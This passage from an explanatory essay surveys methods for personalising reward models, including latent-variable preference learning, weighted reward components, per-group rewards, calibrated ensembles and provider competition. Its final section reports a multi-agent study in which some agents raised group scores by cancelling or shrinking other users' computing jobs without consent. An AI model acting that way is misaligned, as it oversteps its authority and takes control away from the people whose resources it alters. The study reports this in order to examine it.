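Steering works only if users can describe what they want. Many can't, but they can still say which of two answers they prefer. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, use such choices to estimate a latent variable z, a list of numbers that represents whatever makes one user's judgements differ from another's. Training repeats four steps:

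1. Take several comparisons by the same annotator.
2. Have a neural network, the encoder, turn them into a probability distribution q(z) over possible values of z.
3. Draw a value of z and give it to the reward model, so that an answer's score is r(x, y, z) instead of r(x, y).
4. Adjust both networks to raise the average of log σ(r(x, y⁺, z) − r(x, y⁻, z)), minus KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)).

The first part of the objective rewards correct predictions of this annotator's choices. The second part penalizes moving away from the prior p(z), the distribution the system uses for someone with no recorded choices. The developer then trains a policy that also takes z as an input, so one model can behave differently for different users. The only extra information this needs is which comparisons came from the same person.

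Poddar and colleagues report a 10% to 25% improvement over earlier methods, including a single pooled reward, on language datasets with conflicting preferences.

The method can also fail without an obvious sign. If each annotator has made few comparisons and the reward network is very flexible, the network can learn to ignore z. The encoder can then return the prior for everyone, which reduces the penalty to zero, and all users share one reward again. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found this failure in the method of Poddar and colleagues. To address it, they create fictitious annotators with reversed preferences and use the mirror-image relationship to guide the encoder. An auditor could similarly reverse a user's past choices, and if the rewards don't change, the model isn't really personalised.

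### Weighted sums of shared components

A simpler approach gives every user the same components but different weights. With K components, user i's reward is

rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ₁φ₁(x, y) + … + wᵢₖφₖ(x, y), with k = K in the last term.

Each component φ scores an answer the same way for every user, but each user has their own weights w. For example, Ann might give gentleness a weight of 2 and detail a weight of 1, while Ben gives them weights of −1 and 2.

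| Feedback | Gentleness | Detail | Ann's reward | Ben's reward | Reward with average weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gentle and short | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| candid and detailed | −1 | 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| gentle and detailed | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Ann should get the gentle, detailed feedback and Ben the candid, detailed feedback. A shared reward with the average of their weights (0.5 and 1.5) would give both of them the gentle version, which scores 2 points lower for Ben than the candid one.

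Now suppose a new user, Cara, compares the two detailed versions. They differ only in gentleness, so her choice is evidence only about her weight on gentleness. Comparing the two gentle versions would give evidence only about her weight on detail. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, choose each new question to reduce uncertainty about a user's weights as much as possible. They estimate the weights from 10 to 20 answers, whereas training a separate reward model for each user typically takes thousands.

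With simulated users, five answers were enough for the personal rewards to outperform a standard reward model. Real users preferred GPT-4o's personalised answers to its default answers in 67% of comparisons. That is clearly above 50%, but the test did not compare personal rewards with a pooled reward trained on the same data. *LoRe (2025)*, another method based on shared components, reports better predictions for new users than earlier methods, even as the number of users grows.

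A few choices are enough because the components have already been learned, so only the user's weights need to be estimated. Ten choices between two answers can produce only 1,024 different patterns, so they can sort users into types but can't capture everything about a person. So few choices also leave the weights very uncertain. If Cara picks the candid version, her weight on gentleness could be −0.5 or −5. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises earlier methods for storing only a single estimate of each weight and estimates a distribution instead.

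Some of these methods require weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Ben could not have a weight of −1 on gentleness under this restriction, so the system could represent his taste only if another component rewarded candour. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) drops the restriction so that the model can represent people who dislike what others value.

The components also have no fixed meaning. Shenfeld and colleagues note that different combinations of components and weights can produce exactly the same rewards. For example, if we replaced gentleness and detail with their sum and their difference, and changed Ann's weights from 2 and 1 to 1.5 and 0.5, every prediction would stay the same. This makes it harder to let users inspect and correct what a system has inferred about them, because Ann wouldn't know what a weight of 1.5 on "component one" means.

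### How much disagreement there is to capture

Personalisation can improve predictions only where people disagree. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) gives figures on disagreement for four datasets in which several judges compared the same pair of answers.

| Dataset | Pairs | Average judges per pair | Average share who chose the majority's answer |
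|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 (model-based scores, not people) | 76% |
| Reddit TL;DR (summaries) | 3,217 | 7.6 | 84% |

A pooled reward predicts the same choice for everyone, so the last column shows the highest accuracy it could reach on these judgements. Perfect personalisation could add at most 37 percentage points on MultiPref and 16 on the Reddit summaries. The real limit is lower because some disagreement comes from careless or inconsistent choices. MultiPref's 63% is also lower than the 69% average rate at which four people choosing at random would side with their own majority, so it probably reflects how the researchers selected the pairs or counted ties.

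PRISM, a large dataset, links people's profiles to their feedback on individual interactions, so researchers can check whether a profile predicts what its owner prefers. According to Wu and Bodhwani, another large dataset, Community Alignment, illustrates a limit on any such data: people can choose only among the answers they see. If Ann and Ben see two gentle answers, they may well pick the same one and appear to agree. Recruiting more diverse annotators wouldn't solve this, because the answers themselves lack diversity.

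### One reward for each group

Developers can also train a separate reward for each group of users. According to the survey by Halpern and colleagues, they usually group annotators by demographics or by similar choices.

Suppose 60% of users prefer direct answers and 40% prefer cautious ones. The developer divides them into two equal groups, and 90% of the first group and 30% of the second prefer direct answers. Giving everyone direct answers suits 60% of users. Giving the first group direct answers and the second group cautious ones suits 90% of the first and 70% of the second, or 80% overall. The method doesn't help the remaining 20%, who are minorities within their groups.

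Smaller groups would reduce this problem, but each would have less data. Even annotators who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, as Halpern and colleagues point out in their paper on calibrated rewards. Auditors also need results for each group. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two equally sized groups in which 80% and 20% of people choose answer A. A model that predicts 20% and 80% is wrong about both groups, but its overall figure of 50% is correct.

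### Ensembles that reproduce the votes

The 2025 paper on calibrated rewards trains an ensemble, a small set of weighted reward functions, without using groups. An ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the reward functions that score the first answer higher have a total weight equal to the share of annotators who prefer it.

For the 30/45/25 population, three rewards, each with one group's ranking and weighted by that group's share, can together reproduce every pairwise vote, including the cycle that no single reward can match. The method works without a record of who cast each vote, because it uses only the split of votes on each pair.

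A large population doesn't require a large ensemble if some error is acceptable. Suppose we draw k annotators at random and give their rewards equal weight. If a share p of the population prefers the first of two answers, the ensemble's estimate of p has an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). At least one possible draw must do as well as the average, so 25 rewards can bring the average squared error down to 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of about 10 percentage points. This proves that a small ensemble exists, but finding a perfectly calibrated one is NP-hard, even for a single prompt.

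The practical method therefore adds one reward at a time:

1. Fit the first reward to the vote shares, keeping minority votes instead of replacing them with majority labels.
2. Calculate how far the ensemble's predicted share is from the actual share on each pair.
3. Fit the next reward to these errors.
4. Readjust all the weights, and repeat until more rewards stop helping.

Halpern and colleagues trained eight reward models on each of the four datasets, starting from Llama 3 8B. On new prompts, ensembles of two to four reward models had a lower squared error than any single reward model could achieve if it counted as a full vote for the answer it scored higher. Most of the improvement came from the first six or so reward models.

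Beating the best single reward is less impressive on some datasets than on others. An ensemble of any reward and its exact opposite, weighted equally, predicts a 50–50 split on every pair without having learned anything about people's preferences. Yet its average squared error is lower than the best single reward's whenever the average majority share is below 75%, as it is in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The average share in the Reddit summaries is 84%, so the result there is much better evidence that the ensemble learned how people divide.

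Once trained, an ensemble can support any of the three forms of pluralism. The developer can show an answer from each policy, let the user pick a policy, or draw one at random according to the weights. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that fitting pairwise data doesn't guarantee that random drawing will return each answer as often as people rank it first. If half of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, two equally weighted rewards with the rankings B, A, C and C, A, B reproduce the tie between every pair. Drawing between them would return B half the time, although no annotator ranks it first.

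They also show how to remove "outlier" rewards, which disagree with the population unusually often, with only a limited loss of calibration. If 90% of people disagree with the other 10% on every pair, the minority's reward counts as an outlier under one of the permitted settings. Removing it raises the squared error by only 0.01 but eliminates the minority's viewpoint entirely. Since unusual views aren't necessarily harmful, a developer who wants to exclude dangerous views needs a separate test for danger.

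### Competition between providers

All these methods assume that the developer wants to serve its users. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, ask whether competition can protect users from providers with other goals, such as selling a drug. In their model, each provider first commits to how its chatbot will behave. Each user then picks the provider that is best for her, talks to its chatbot and takes an action.

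The result depends on two assumptions, which together make up "weak market alignment". Let Fⱼᵢ measure how much provider j likes what user i does, given the facts of the case. The assumptions are that, apart from constants and small errors,

- provider j's utility is a weighted sum of Fⱼᵢ over users, with no negative weights
- user i's utility is a weighted sum of Fⱼᵢ over providers, with no negative weights.

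No single provider has to share a user's goals, but the providers' combined interests must match hers. Only some providers in the market need to satisfy the assumptions.

If providers can treat each user differently, then in every Nash equilibrium (where no provider can gain by changing only its own behaviour) user i's utility is at least

uᵢ* − 2ε_U − 2ε_P · μᵢ.

Here uᵢ* is what she would get from a perfectly aligned provider that had only the information these providers share. The numbers ε_U and ε_P measure how far the assumptions about users and providers are from holding exactly, and μᵢ depends on the weights.

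The proof is short when the assumptions hold exactly. Suppose Ann gets less than her benchmark. Any of these providers could offer her the ideal chatbot, and she would switch to it. In equilibrium no provider gains by offering it, so none of the terms F that make up her utility would rise. Her utility is a sum of those terms with nonnegative weights, so it wouldn't rise either. But the ideal chatbot would make her better off, which is a contradiction.

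Personalisation matters because a provider can make Ann this offer without changing anything for Ben. As an example without personalisation, suppose there are two providers and two users, and each user must pick the one correct option out of 11. A correct choice is worth 1 to the user and giving up is worth 0.1, slightly more than a random guess. Provider 1 gains 1/3 if user 1 chooses correctly and 2/3 if user 2 gives up. Provider 2 gains 1/3 if user 2 chooses correctly and 2/3 if user 1 gives up.

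If everyone must see the same chatbot, telling one user the answer tells both. A provider that did this would get 1/3 instead of 2/3, so both providers stay silent and each user gets 0.1. With personal chatbots, provider 1 informs user 1, provider 2 informs user 2, and each user gets 1. The providers get only 1/3 each and would both prefer mutual silence. They face the same dilemma as Ann and Ben at k = 2, except that here it benefits the users.

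The assumptions are demanding, though. Suppose two drug companies each want doctors to prescribe their own drug, whatever the patient needs. No weighted sum of the companies' interests can then match a doctor's wish to prescribe the right drug. If the right drug is worth 1 to the doctor and the wrong one 0, ε_U is at least 1/2, and the guarantee drops to zero. The model also assumes that users choose the provider that serves them best, which is difficult if they can't tell when a chatbot has left out a useful option.

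More importantly for Sen's theorem, users in the model care only about their own actions. This rules out nosy preferences, so the result can't show that competition resolves conflicts over them. The model also ignores harm to anyone outside the conversation.

Collina and colleagues tested the assumptions on American opinion surveys, treating demographic groups as users and language models as providers. Combinations of models fitted a group's views better than the best single model, and the fit improved as more models were added. Among ideological groups, very conservative respondents were consistently the hardest to fit. The researchers measured average errors, while the theorem depends on the worst case. They also defined a user's utility from an answer as the share of her group who chose it, so an answer that most of her group chose would get a high utility even if she rejects it.

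### What developers still decide for everyone

Personalisation nearly removes the need for social choice on matters that affect only the reader. Ann and Ben can each get the feedback they want without a vote, and Sen's conflict returns only if both care more about each other's feedback than about their own. But several decisions in a personalised system must still be made for all its users together.

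One decision is which components to learn. Suppose a developer can add one more. A component for humour would reduce the prediction loss by 0.1 per comparison for 40% of annotators, while one for text that works well with a screen reader would reduce it by 0.5 for 2%. If everyone makes equally many comparisons, training will produce the humour component, because it lowers the average loss by 0.04 instead of 0.01. People who use screen readers then can't get what they need by answering more questions, because no weighting of the learned components represents it. Freedman's system also keeps its components fixed when it updates to reflect new values. The updates therefore take little compute, but a new concern has no effect if the old components can't represent it.

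New users also need a default. Before Cara has answered any questions, the system has to rely on a prior or an average, and in the feedback example the average weights suit Ann better than Ben. If only 5% of users answered the questions, the other 95% would keep the default. Choosing that default is the same problem as choosing a shared answer, so the developer still has to choose between the Borda count and other voting rules.

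How training divides effort among users is harder to notice. When one policy serves many users, improving it for Ann may make it worse for Ben. Poddar and colleagues point out that comparisons don't fix the scale of a user's reward, so the learned scales can differ widely. If Ann's rewards run from 0 to 10 and Ben's from 0 to 1, moving Ann a tenth of the way up her scale counts ten times as much as doing the same for Ben. They put everyone's rewards on a bounded scale, which makes training work better. Doing so also amounts to a judgement about how to compare one person's gains with another's, which Arrow tried to avoid.

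Some answers have to be the same for everyone, such as the wording of a public notice. For these cases, Freedman uses personal rewards as a jury. The language model proposes several answers, each juror's reward ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Her main rule is instant-runoff voting, partly because near-copies of an answer don't split the vote. It repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first choices. Knowing everyone's preferences precisely doesn't settle which rule to use, and different rules can pick different answers. With the 30/45/25 population as the jury, instant-runoff voting picks answer 1, while the Borda count picks answer 2.

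In tests with simulated people from different centuries, Freedman found that both the choice of jurors and the voting rule could substantially change the outcome. Wu and Bodhwani describe a related problem with giving every viewpoint equal weight. If there are three viewpoints and the developer splits one into two similar versions, those two together get half the weight instead of a third, even though nobody's opinion has changed.

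Personal agents raise the same issue when they act on things that people share. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator serving all users with teams in which each user had their own agent. The table shows results for teams whose agents could message each other. The first two rows give the value achieved as a percentage of the best possible, and the last gives the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient permanently losing theirs.

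| Shared resource | Claude Opus 5: team | Claude Opus 5: coordinator | Claude Sonnet 5: team | Claude Sonnet 5: coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| queue for merging code | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| clinic calendar | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

Much of this gap comes from poor coordination rather than conflicting preferences. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the clinic, better instructions raised the teams' success rates to 95.3% and 91.8%, above those of the coordinators.

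The computing budget also creates a conflict, because it can't cover everyone's jobs. Paliskara and colleagues improved the results by adding a lead agent, and in groups of four or eight, a lead told to rank jobs by value outperformed the coordinator. But "value" meant the total of the scores that the researchers had assigned to each user's jobs. Maximising that total is an aggregation rule, and it can leave a user whose jobs are low-priority with nothing.

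Some agents raised the total by cancelling or shrinking other users' jobs without consent. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models did this between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. The operator of the shared budget therefore has to decide whether users keep control of their own jobs even when the group would achieve more if they didn't. An agent that serves only one user can't make that decision for everyone.
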